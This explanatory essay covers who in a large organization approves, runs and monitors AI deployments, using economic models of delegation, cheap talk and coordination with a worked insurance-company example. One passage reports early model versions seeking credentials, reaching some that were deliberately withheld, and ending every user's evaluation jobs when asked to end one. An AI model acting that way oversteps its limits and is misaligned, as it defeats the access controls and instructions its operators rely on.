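# Centralized and decentralized control of AI deployment decisions in large organizations

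## What an AI deployment decision is and who can hold it

Every large organization that uses artificial intelligence has some way, written or unwritten, of settling who may deploy an AI system and who may stop it. Sometimes headquarters decides, through a risk office, a review board or a chief AI officer. Sometimes the people who will use the system decide, such as a division, a product team, an agency office or a hospital department. Many organizations split the decision between the two. The question of how much to decide at the top is far older than AI. Economists debated it in the 1940s for the planning of whole economies, and again in the 1980s and 1990s for decisions within firms. Much of the vocabulary below comes from those debates.

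A *deployment decision* is a decision to release an AI system, put it to a new use, widen its access, or keep it running. *The center* is the headquarters body with authority across the whole organization, and a *unit* is any part under it that builds or uses AI. Keeping a system running counts as a decision because systems and their uses change over time, and someone could stop those changes, though quite possibly nobody notices that there is a decision to make. For example, a vendor may swap in a newer model, or a team that bought a tool to summarize customer letters may start letting it answer them.

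### Four cases

A developer can divide the release of a model into several decisions about who gets it and with which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff on February 24, 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic therefore released it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, as it explained in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. Less than three months later, the company released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September it was offering one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks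 in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Claude Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

A human resources department that buys a chatbot to answer staff questions about leave is making a deployment decision, even though the vendor has already made the release decision, the price may fit within the department's own budget, and the manager may think of it as buying software. The chatbot will have a new use and perhaps access to personnel files, and employees will act on its answers.

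A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged" tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. Earlier writers used the term only for systems available exclusively to the developer's own people. The newer definition also covers models that outsiders can buy, which seems the better choice, since a developer that has launched a model publicly must still decide whether to let it maintain the company's training code.

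Internal use involves no launch, and companies face less legal pressure to treat it as a decision. Internal versions may have fewer safeguards and be able to execute code or start training runs, yet legal duties apply mainly at external release, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). California's SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, as Charnock and colleagues note. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment.

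The last case is an *AI agent*, a system that uses tools and accounts to take a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. When a company connects an agent to its payment system, the agent's permissions matter more than the choice of model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has one part on setting an agent's limits and permissions and another on allocating responsibility inside and outside the organization. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) identifies the combination of powers as the main danger. An agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines duties that finance departments have long kept separate, and three administrators could each grant one of those permissions thinking it harmless.

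### Proposing, approving, carrying out, monitoring

The old rule about keeping duties apart has a general form. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, break a decision into four steps:

- **Initiation**: someone generates a proposal.
- **Ratification**: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
- **Implementation**: someone executes what the ratifier chose.
- **Monitoring**: someone measures how well the decision makers performed and rewards them accordingly.

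The steps in an AI deployment decision are proposing a use, approving it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. Monitoring is slightly broader here than usual because it must cover the system's behavior as well as people's performance.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation together "decision management," and ratification and monitoring together "decision control." They hypothesize that surviving organizations separate the two when the people managing decisions do not bear a major share of the financial consequences. One of their examples, from auditing, is that the person responsible for billing should have no part in receiving or recording customers' payments. The payment agent does not meet this requirement. As evidence, they cite large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, all of which separate the two functions. This is suggestive,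 but it does not measure how much worse an organization would do without the separation.

An organization can separate the steps of a decision without centralizing them. In a large organization, the knowledge needed for approving and monitoring is scattered, so Fama and Jensen expect organizations to delegate those steps as well. A department head can approve what her team proposes without involving headquarters. A single decision can also pass back and forth between levels. For the leave chatbot, a supervisor in human resources might propose the purchase, a security office at headquarters might approve it, the department would install it, and the vendor or nobody might monitor it. Whether that company controls AI centrally or locally therefore depends on the step.

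The steps also rely on different evidence, as the internal use of Claude Mythos Preview showed. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff start work as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. This time it added an approval step. For 24 hours, a team from the groups that study whether a model behaves as intended (alignment), how it works inside (interpretability) and how to protect the company's systems (security) ran about a dozen assessments. They compiled a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before opening the model to internal agent tools. The company found the worst behavior later, by monitoring its staff's use of the model. Early versions had searched for credentials and in several cases reached some that the company had deliberately withheld. In another case, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job and it ended similar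 jobs belonging to every user. The company has said it will repeat the 24-hour review for future models, but an organization that relied on approval alone, without monitoring, would have missed these incidents.

### Rights, authority and knowledge

A *decision right* is the recognized power to make a given decision, or to approve or veto it. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define it as the right to decide on and take an action. They note that in a market, someone who knows how to make better use of a thing can buy the right to it, but a manager inside a firm cannot buy or sell her decision rights. The firm therefore has to assign these rights by rule and give each holder a reason to use them well. Brickley, Smith and Zimmerman (2020), in *The Economics of Organizational Architecture*, treat these two tasks as the main problems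 in designing an organization.

A person or group can hold the right to make a decision without controlling it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the official right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Real authority usually lies with whoever has the information, because a poorly informed superior will approve a subordinate's proposal rather than risk choosing something worse. A review board that goes through forty AI proposals in an afternoon has formal authority over all of them but real authority over perhaps three. Something similar can happen between a person and a machine. Computer Weekly reported the Singaporean authority's warning about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably in the past. A clerk who approves every payment an AI agent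 proposes still has formal authority but little real authority.

*Local knowledge* is knowledge of particular circumstances that is hard to pass to someone elsewhere. The idea goes back to Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), whose examples include an idle machine and a half-empty freighter, details that are lost in aggregate statistics. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so a unit that forwards a forty-page description of its workflow may not have transferred any knowledge. Headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to transfer. In Jensen and Meckling's example, a machine operator knows the quirks of one machine, while the chief financial officer knows what bears on the firm's capital structure.

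Hayek argued for decentralization, but he also wrote that the "man on the spot" cannot decide on local facts alone and needs information about the wider system. In a market, prices provide much of that information. Inside an organization, a claims department cannot learn from prices that nineteen other departments depend on the same AI model.

### Three arrangements

Under a *central* arrangement, the center holds the right to approve every deployment and usually monitors deployments as well, while units propose uses and carry them out. The center typically uses a *release gate*, an approval required before anyone may deploy a system. For agents, it can build the gate into software. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a shared "Policy Kernel" that would check agents across the organization against a common policy, replacing separate rules built into each application. This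 would make the rules consistent, but not necessarily suited to each unit's work.

Under a *decentralized* arrangement, each unit approves and monitors its own deployments. The center may publish advice but has no veto. One argument for this arrangement is that whoever bears the consequences of an action should have the final say over it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) sets out this view in discussing how power is divided between the company that supplies a model and the organization that deploys it. Inside an organization, the same principle favors the unit when the unit bears the loss, but the center when the loss falls on other units.

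In a *federated* arrangement, the center sets minimum rules and reviews high-risk cases, while units decide the rest. This requires sorting cases, usually by classes of use called risk tiers. Aghion and Tirole observe that many such intermediate allocations are possible, since a superior can give a subordinate formal authority over some decisions and keep the others. Large law and accounting partnerships worked this way long before AI. As Fama and Jensen describe them, small teams make most decisions about their own clients, and a board of partners ratifies and monitors larger matters, such as where to open an office. The precedent applies imperfectly to AI because partners share the profits and the liability, so a team's mistakes cost its own members money, while a salaried unit manager usually has much less at stake.

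### A company with twenty units

Suppose an insurance group has twenty units, each building its own tools on the same vendor's language model under a contract that headquarters negotiated. The motor claims unit uses the model to sort incoming claims, the recruitment unit uses it to rank applications, and the payments unit is trying out an agent that settles small repair bills. A central risk office of six people is responsible for AI risk across the group.

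The staff of motor claims know a good deal that the risk office does not:

- The model misreads handwritten estimates from small garages.
- Claims handlers check its sorting carefully on a quiet day and click straight through it after a storm.
- A wrongly rejected customer complains at once, whereas a wrongly delayed one may simply wait.
- Two handlers have begun using the tool to draft rejection letters, which nobody mentioned in the original request.

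The risk office has knowledge of its own:

- All twenty units depend on the same model, so a bad update would reach them on the same day.
- The vendor has announced a new version, and the contract limits what it will pay if something breaks.
- Recruitment had an incident last month that motor claims could easily repeat.
- The payments agent acts on claims that the motor claims tool has sorted, so an error in one becomes a payment in the other.
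- The insurance regulator has started asking questions about automated rejections.

If the company gives approval to the risk office, the office can see the shared model and the links between units but knows little about the units' work. If each unit approves its own deployments, it knows the work but has less reason to consider costs that fall on the other nineteen. Jensen and Meckling describe this as a tradeoff between the costs of poor information and the costs of inconsistent objectives, and they expect an organization to bear some of both even at the best balance.

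## How local knowledge is lost when decisions move to the center

If the insurance group gives its risk office the final say over AI tools, the motor claims staff will still know that the model misreads handwritten estimates. But that knowledge will affect the decision only if it reaches the risk office in a usable form. It may be hard to write down, or out of date by the time it arrives. The staff may also slant what they report, and if they expect to be overruled, they may not bother to gather the information at all. Economists have studied these losses mostly one at a time and mostly in theory.

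### Knowledge that travels badly

Hayek accepted that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. He objected that a central office loses local knowledge when it groups unlike cases together. An AI risk register has this weakness. The entry "document sorting, medium risk, staff check results" would fit the motor claims tool both on a quiet day and after a storm, when staff have practically stopped checking.

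Hayek also linked the problem to change. If circumstances never changed, a planner could draw up one good plan and keep to it. Likewise, a central office could approve a claims tool just once if the garages, the handlers' habits and the vendor's model stayed the same.

According to Jensen and Meckling, an organization that leaves decisions with the people who have the knowledge must also give them a reason to decide well. This is hard for AI deployments because a manager's bonus can easily reflect the hours a tool saved her department, but is much less likely to reflect an error that surfaced in another department.

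Delay makes local knowledge less useful even when everyone shares the same aims. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares decision-makers who see only their own current conditions with those who see everyone's conditions, but late. In the simplest case, the task is to estimate the current average of two sensors with independent readings. One current reading gives a better estimate than two old ones once the old ones are more than about 0.35 of a "coherence time" old, where coherence time measures how slowly readings lose their predictive value. If the coherence time were 30 days, the break-even age would be about ten days.

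Coordination moves that point. Moeller and Krishnamachari also model deciders who draw on a shared resource, so that each has a cost of its own and all of them share a cost that depends on total use. For twenty units and a coherence time of 30 days, their formula gives these break-even ages for the complete but late picture:

| Weight on the shared cost, relative to each unit's own cost | Break-even age |
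|---|---|
| One tenth | about 1 day |
| Equal | about 10 days |
| Five times | about 26 days |

The more the units depend on each other, the longer it is worth waiting for information from all of them. A quarterly inventory of AI tools, which is 45 days old on average, would be too old in all three cases. The center can also send its summary to the units, which can then decide using the summary and their own local knowledge. Moeller and Krishnamachari note that extra information cannot hurt a decider who is free to ignore it.

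### How much a biased report can convey

Suppose the unit's knowledge is easy to state and perfectly fresh. A manager could then simply tell headquarters, but headquarters may have no way to check what she says. Economists call this *cheap talk*: costless reporting that the receiver cannot verify and that binds nobody. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed a sender who knows something relevant and a receiver who makes a decision that affects them both. When their preferences differ, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

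Suppose, for example, that the office must set a limit on the repair bills that the payments unit's agent may settle alone. The best limit for the group is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000, and only the unit knows what it is. The unit always wants a limit $100 higher than that, because it keeps the labor savings while the group bears part of the losses from fraud. Each side's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the difference between the limit set and the limit it wants.

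If the office believed every report, a unit whose best limit was $400 would report $500. The office would learn to subtract $100, the unit would add another $100, and precise figures would soon become uninformative. With these numbers, the unit can credibly report only whether the best limit is below or above $300, and the office then sets the limit at the middle of the reported range, $150 or $650. A unit whose best limit is exactly $300 would like $400, which is equally far from both. Below $300 the unit prefers $150, and above $300 it prefers $650, so it has no reason to misstate its range.

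The office's typical error (the root mean square) is then about $176. If it had let the payments unit set the limit, the error would have been $100 every time. Delegation beats consultation whenever the unit's bias is small enough for its reports to convey anything, which here means under $250. With a larger bias, the reports convey nothing and the office can only set the limit at $500, with a typical error of $289, so delegation remains better until the bias exceeds $289. Dessein (2002) studied this choice between consulting the better-informed party and delegating to it, and Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization*, later studied it for units that must coordinate with each other.

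Crawford and Sobel found that reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Closer preferences also make it safer to delegate to a unit, and in this example delegation remains better than deciding at the center, even as the reports improve.

Much of the evidence about an AI system is more reliable than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A test score that the risk office can reproduce is verifiable in this sense. The unit cannot inflate the score, but it can omit a test that went badly, which comes close to deliberate concealment. A statement that "handlers check every result" is much closer to cheap talk. A central reviewer therefore has better evidence about the model's error rate than about what busy staff will do when it makes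 errors.

### Why a unit may stop looking

The payments unit knew the right limit from the start, but usually someone has to find it by running trials or watching people work. Aghion and Tirole ask who will make that effort. In their model, a superior and a subordinate, here the risk office and a unit, each choose how hard to study a set of possible projects. More effort gives a better chance of learning what the projects are worth. If the office has formal authority and learns this, it picks the project it prefers. If only the unit learns it, the office approves the unit's proposal.

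The unit therefore benefits from its effort only when the office has failed to learn. If E is the office's chance of learning and b is the unit's benefit from its favorite project, the unit increases its effort until the marginal cost reaches (1 − E)b. It therefore investigates less when the office is better informed. If the unit has formal authority instead, the office cannot overrule it, and the unit increases its effort until the marginal cost reaches (1 − βE)b, where β is the fraction of b that the unit could still expect from the office's favorite project. Unless the two sides' aims coincide completely, this value is higher, so the unit works harder when it has the final say.

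A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the unit's effort gives it a 1 − E chance of learning the answer, where E is the office's chance. If an overloaded office has a 20 percent chance, the unit has an 80 percent chance, and at least one of them learns the answer 84 percent of the time. If the office triples its chance to 60 percent, the unit's falls to 40 percent, and at least one of them learns the answer only 76 percent of the time.

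The more closely the office and the unit agree, the less the office gains from its diligence. Suppose the unit's favorite project is worth half as much to the office as the office's own favorite. The diligent office then gets 68 percent of the best possible result and the overloaded one gets 52 percent, before subtracting anything for the office's effort. If the unit's favorite is worth 90 percent as much, the diligent office does worse, getting 74 percent while the overloaded one gets 78 percent.

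An overloaded headquarters must approve much of what the units propose, and units that expect this investigate more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best-designed firm always gives a superior more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because overload makes her promise not to interfere believable. A promise to spend her time on leisure instead would not be believed. Urgency has a similar effect, since the superior spends less time checking before she approves when a product has a shorter useful life. An office that must review each new version of a vendor's model before the next one arrives will probably pass real authority to the units, even if it doesn't intend to.

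This offers limited reassurance about AI risk, because the basic model assumes that each side's favorite project gives the other side at least some benefit, so a hurried approval never causes serious harm. A tool that exposes customers' files would violate that assumption, and an overloaded office might approve it as readily as any other.

Aghion and Tirole discuss two ways to preserve the units' initiative without accepting every proposal. A superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. She can also let them start projects without prior approval but keep the power to stop a project later at some cost, which she would do only to avoid a large loss. They call this second approach "contingent delegation." It would suit a claims-sorting tool that the company can switch off and whose mistakes accumulate slowly, but would be less suitable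 for a payments agent, since the money may be gone before anyone looks.

Who has the final say also affects what information a unit volunteers. Suppose a unit has early information that would make the central office's own investigation easier. A subordinate unit shares it only if it expects the benefit of a better-informed office to outweigh its own loss of influence. A unit with the final say shares more than a subordinate unit when its aims differ widely from the office's, but can share less when their aims are close.

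Central checks do not always discourage useful work. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring models, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and closer checking improves behavior. A ban on pasting medical records into a public chatbot is a rule of this type, so enforcing it centrally should not discourage anything useful. The discouragement applies to work on open questions, such as which customers a new claims tool treats badly.

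### Two units that must coordinate

A common reason for centralizing is that units affect each other. The business historian Alfred Chandler held that a firm of many units without a managerial hierarchy is little more than a federation of separate offices. By contrast, Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, set up committees in which division managers exchanged information and then kept making their own decisions. Alonso and colleagues built a model to find out when each view is right.

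The model has two units. Each has a decision to make, d₁ or d₂, and local conditions, θ₁ or θ₂, which stand for the decision that would suit it best if it were alone. In the insurance group, d₁ could be how far motor claims lets its tool act without human checks, and d₂ the same for the payments agent that relies on its output. Unit 1's profit is

π₁ = −(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The first term is the loss from a decision that does not suit local conditions. The second is the loss from a decision that differs from the other unit's, weighted by δ. Unit 2's profit has the same form. The manager of unit 1 maximizes λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂, where λ lies between ½ and 1 and measures *own-unit bias*, the extra weight she gives her own unit's results. Headquarters maximizes π₁ + π₂.

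Each of the two managers sees only her own unit's conditions, which vary evenly around zero and independently of the other unit's. Under centralization, both managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralization, they report to each other and then decide separately, at the same time. In both cases the reports are cheap talk, meaning that they can't be verified and carry no direct penalty for lying.

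Managers exaggerate under both arrangements. Headquarters compromises between the units more than either manager would like, so a manager whose conditions call for a high d₁ claims that they call for an even higher one. Between managers the motive is to pull the colleague's decision toward one's own. The amount by which a manager would like to overstate her conditions, as a fraction of their true value, is

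- b_C = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ) when she reports to headquarters
- b_D = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ) when she reports to the other manager

The first fraction rises with δ and the second falls. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters pushes harder for a compromise and responds less to what each manager says about her own unit. She therefore exaggerates more, and headquarters learns less. But a fellow manager who badly needs to match her decision pays more attention to her report, so she has less need to exaggerate to him.

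Alonso and colleagues measure what gets lost by the share of the variation in local conditions that the listener still cannot pin down after the report. The share is b/(3 + 4b), using whichever b applies. With λ = 0.6 the formula gives:

| Importance of coordination (δ) | Lost in reports to headquarters | Lost in reports between units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 5.3% |

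The two managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because each manager's aims are closer to headquarters' than to the other manager's. The difference in how much they tell shrinks toward zero as δ grows.

The paper's best-known result is that decentralization gives higher total profit, however much coordination matters, when λ is above ½ but below 17/28, or about 0.607. A manager at that upper threshold values a dollar of her own unit's profit about 1.55 times as much as a dollar of the other unit's. Above the threshold, decentralization is still more profitable when δ is small, but centralization is more profitable when both δ and the bias are large enough. The two arrangements are equally profitable when managers have no bias.

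### The example with δ = 2

Total expected profit follows from three quantities, besides the shares lost in reports, S_C and S_D:

- A_C = 2δ / (1 + 4δ)
- A_D = 2δ(λ² + δ) / (λ + 2δ)²
- B_D = δ²(4λ³ + 6λ²δ + 2δ² − λ²) / [(λ + δ)²(λ + 2δ)²]

If the variances of the two units' conditions add up to 1, the centralized payoff is −[A_C + (1 − A_C)S_C] and the decentralized payoff is −[A_D + B_D·S_D].

When δ = 2, A_C is 4/9. With λ = 0.6, the centralized payoff is −(0.4444 + 0.5556 × 0.0426) = −0.4681, and the decentralized payoff is −(0.4461 + 0.3586 × 0.0591) = −0.4673. With λ = 0.9, the centralized payoff is −(0.4444 + 0.5556 × 0.1060) = −0.5033, and the decentralized payoff is −(0.4681 + 0.3927 × 0.1492) = −0.5267.

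Even a perfectly informed headquarters would get only −0.4444, because two units with different conditions cannot both have what suits them and also match. The useful comparison is how far each arrangement falls short of that figure, and why:

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized payoff | −0.4681 | −0.5033 |
| Decentralized payoff | −0.4673 | −0.5267 |
| Centralized shortfall, all from poor information | 0.0236 | 0.0589 |
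| Decentralized shortfall from poor information | 0.0212 | 0.0586 |
| Decentralized shortfall from biased decisions | 0.0017 | 0.0237 |

When managers are mildly biased, decentralization does better than centralization by only 0.0008. The managers tell each other less than they would tell headquarters, but the missing information does less harm because each manager already knows her own conditions. When managers are strongly biased, centralization does better by 0.0234, roughly thirty times that margin. Poor information then does about as much harm under both arrangements, and almost all of the difference comes from managers putting their own units first. With δ = 2, the two arrangements perform equally well at a λ of about 0.63.

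The 17/28 result shows which arrangement does better, but not by how much. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 20, decentralization is ahead by less than 0.0001, which is too little to justify reorganizing a company. The result for units that hardly affect each other may be more practical. With δ = 0.1, even managers with λ = 0.9 do better on their own, at −0.1550 against −0.1635 under headquarters. If the leave chatbot in human resources has little to do with any other department's tools, the manager's bias is a weak reason to take the decision away from her.

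### How well the model fits AI risk

The evidence for the model is thin. In 2008 Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that had tested its predictions, so they offered company histories instead. Before 1918, General Motors gave its division managers a fixed share of their own divisions' profits, and some could gain by acting against the corporation's interests. The company later tied bonuses to the whole corporation's results as well, a change Sloan considered almost as important as the committees. In the early 1990s, BP's exploration arm created nearly 50 semi-autonomous business units, whose heads at first concentrated on their own results. BP then set up peer groups among them and began to reward and promote people for helping other units. Both histories fit the theory, but two well-known successes don't show how often the same approach fails.

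The headquarters in the model is also more neutral than a real risk office, since it wants only the highest total profit. Alonso and colleagues say the results would be similar if it favored one of the units, but a risk office may instead lean toward refusal, because people blame it for incidents and seldom for turning down useful tools. If so, it will sometimes refuse a tool that both units rightly want, and they will have even more reason to exaggerate.

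A more serious problem is that the model assigns the same loss to a decision that is too bold as to one that is too cautious by the same amount. A claims department that is too cautious forgoes some labor savings, whereas one that is too bold might wrongly reject thousands of customers before anybody notices. Delegation won in the payments example because a limit $100 too high was no worse than one $100 too low. When errors in one direction are far more dangerous, the center may be right to keep the decision even with poorer information. The model's profits also leave out harm to outsiders, which neither the units nor headquarters would count.

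The threshold of 17/28 assumes that two equal units decide at the same time, which rarely happens in AI adoption. If one unit decides first, it can choose what suits it, knowing that the other will have to adjust. Alonso and colleagues find that centralization then performs better for any bias, however small, once coordination matters enough. For a given δ, decentralization still performs better if the bias is small enough, but no single threshold holds for every δ. An insurance group in which motor claims deploys AI first and the payments unit must build on its choice is closer to this sequential case.

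The model also assumes that headquarters cannot commit itself to how it will use reports, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. In economic models where an organization can make such commitments, and so induce honest reports, centralization is at least as good as decentralization. A real risk office can commit itself to some extent by publishing its criteria and promising, for example, that a weakness a unit discloses will lead to an extra safeguard and not to a refusal. Such a promise will encourage honest reports only if the office keeps it even when the disclosed weakness turns out to be embarrassing.

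After these adjustments, 17/28 can't be applied to any actual claims manager. The mechanism behind it seems more robust. When the center insists on one standard for everybody, each unit has a reason to exaggerate how unusual its case is, and the center then has good reason to discount what it hears.

### When AI carries the knowledge

All these arguments depend on local knowledge staying with local people unless they pass it on. AI may change that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI capable of all human cognitive work would favor the center in two ways. It can turn know-how that people once carried in their heads into data that headquarters can copy, and it can let headquarters take in far more information at once.

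Their model concerns who should own a firm's assets, given that ownership affects how much effort people invest. When a café manager can't transfer her knowledge of the neighborhood to others, the business does better if she also owns the café, because she then has more reason to keep learning. Once AI can record and transfer that knowledge, headquarters can own the café and have the knowledge too, which makes the gains from coordination possible again.

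The second part of the argument starts from limited attention. Suppose headquarters can handle only K of its N units. Coordination by the center multiplies the value of each party's investment by some factor, and centralization is certain to be better if that factor exceeds

(N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where a is the fraction of that value a manager could realize on her own. Take twenty units and a = 0.2. A headquarters that can follow five of them needs coordination to multiply the value by about 4.9. If AI lets it follow all twenty, 1.2 is enough.

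Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to early signs in retail. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. These cases show that decisions can move upward once knowledge is codified, but both involve routine choices where a mistake soon shows up in the day's sales. The effects of a claims tool on people who never complain are much harder to see.

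Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge limits of this kind. Machine learning does worse on rare cases, and in medicine those are the cases where safety-critical errors matter most. Some signals are available only to a person on the spot, some laws require a human decision, and local control may work better in turbulent periods. They expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. That may be right in the long run, but a company deciding on a new AI tool today usually faces both rare cases and a turbulent period.

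The economist Avi Goldfarb raises a different objection in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter. Goldfarb observes that headquarters has unwritten knowledge too. In a franchise, headquarters often holds the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already spells out much of what the outlets do. AI could give those skills to a restaurant owner, who could then forecast demand and manage stock without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow downward but expect the center to keep its advantage where units depend heavily on each other.

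Goldfarb's point seems strong for AI deployment, because much of what the insurance group's risk office knows is already in documents, such as the vendor contract, the notice of a new version and the report on the incident in recruitment. An AI system could bring these documents to the motor claims team at least as easily as it could bring knowledge of the handlers' habits to headquarters.

However, knowing about other units does not make a manager care about them. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, with δ = 2 as before, if everyone could see every unit's conditions, headquarters would reach −0.4444. The units deciding separately would reach −0.4461 with λ = 0.6 and −0.4681 with λ = 0.9. Sharing all information removes the advantage that decentralization had in that model and leaves only the loss from bias, which is trivial at λ = 0.6 and substantial at λ = 0.9.

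A central system could probably use the motor claims tool's logs to find the misread estimates, the hurried clicks after a storm and the rejection letters that nobody had mentioned. It would have more trouble finding the customers whose claims the tool wrongly delayed, because justified and unjustified delays look the same in the logs. Somebody has to check the files to tell them apart. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, the handlers are less likely to do that for an office that already sees nearly everything and can overrule them.

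## How separate decisions by units add up to risks nobody chose

Suppose the insurance group responds to these losses by letting each of its twenty units approve its own AI tools. Each unit knows its own work well, and each decision may look sensible, but the group can still end up with more risk than anyone in it would have accepted. This happens partly because managers put their own units first, as in the model with two divisions, but much of the excess risk would arise even if every manager cared only about the group.

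### Costs that fall on somebody else

A *spillover* is a cost or benefit of one unit's decision that falls on other units or on outsiders. Suppose the recruitment unit wants an agent that reads applications, searches the group's shared files and writes to candidates. The agent would save the unit $100,000. Its expected harm is $150,000, mostly from the chance that it discloses something confidential, but the unit would bear only 30 percent of that, or $45,000. The unit deploys the agent because it expects to gain $55,000, while the group as a whole has an expected loss of $50,000.

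Recruitment has judged the risk correctly, but it would deploy at any expected harm up to about 33, while the group would want it to stop at 10. Now suppose all twenty units face the same choice, and the 70 percent of harm that each unit doesn't bear itself falls evenly on the other nineteen. If they all deploy, each unit saves 10, bears 4.5 of its own harm and 10.5 of the others', and ends up 5 worse off than if none had deployed. A unit that held back alone would be 10.5 worse off, because it would suffer the others' harm without the savings.

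Leaks of confidential information are a realistic source of such harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes "context leakage," in which an agent that works for several people puts one person's information into another's answer. Developers train most language models to serve a single user, so the models are unreliable at tracking who may see what. The report cites tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarizing meetings between several parties leaked private information roughly 40 percent of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. If one department connected such an agent to save time and it leaked another department's files, the second department would get the complaints.

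Economists usually recommend charging the unit for the harm it causes elsewhere. If headquarters charges recruitment 10.5, the unit compares a gain of 10 with a cost of 15 and drops the agent, or looks for a safer version that cannot open the shared files. The unit still makes the decision, and headquarters doesn't need to know what the agent is worth to the unit.

However, headquarters needs to know how much harm a unit causes. If it asks in advance, the unit loses nothing by giving a false answer. If it waits and charges for the harm that actually occurs, it has to work out who caused it. Reid and colleagues give three reasons this can fail when several agents are involved. The record may be incomplete, or it may be too tangled for anyone to find the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs help with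 the first two problems. With the third, headquarters can only divide the charge among all the units involved, so each again pays for only part of the harm it contributes to.

Charges also work badly for rare disasters. An expected harm of 15 might be a 1 percent chance of losing 1,500. If headquarters can take at most 200 from a unit's budget, the expected charge is only 2, and the unit deploys. Cutting a manager's bonus has the same weakness, since the bonus can't fall below zero. For harms of this size, a firm limit on what the agent can access is more dependable than a charge. Harm to applicants or customers enters the calculation only if a law, a court or the company's own rules attach a cost to it.

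### The most optimistic unit decides

Now suppose all twenty units want only what is best for the group. Any of them could connect the shared customer database to an outside AI service, and one connection would expose the data as much as twenty would. The connection's true value to the group is −1. Each unit estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and makes the connection if its estimate is positive.

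A given unit makes this mistake about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the twenty makes it is

1 − 0.841²⁰ ≈ 0.97

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. With only four units, the chance that at least one goes ahead is already about 50 percent. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this before him, and it would happen as soon as any one of them thought it harmless.

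The curse applies only when several units could each take the same step and all of them would share the consequences. This is true of publishing an AI model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies, but not of motor claims' own sorting tool. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that one team at Amazon Web Services took less than a week to get an open-source AI model from the first idea to publication. There may be good commercial reasons for such speed, but it leaves other teams little time to offer a second estimate.

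Pooling the estimates works very well if their errors are independent. The average of twenty estimates has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the chance that it comes out positive is about 4 in a million. A majority vote does nearly as well, since the chance that most of the estimates are positive is below 1 in 10,000.

The units have probably watched the same vendor demonstration and read the same test results, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If each unit's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error across 20 units has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/20. Adding more units shrinks only the second term.

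| Correlation between units' errors | Chance that at least one unit deploys alone | Chance that the pooled estimate is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | about 0.0004% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 8% |

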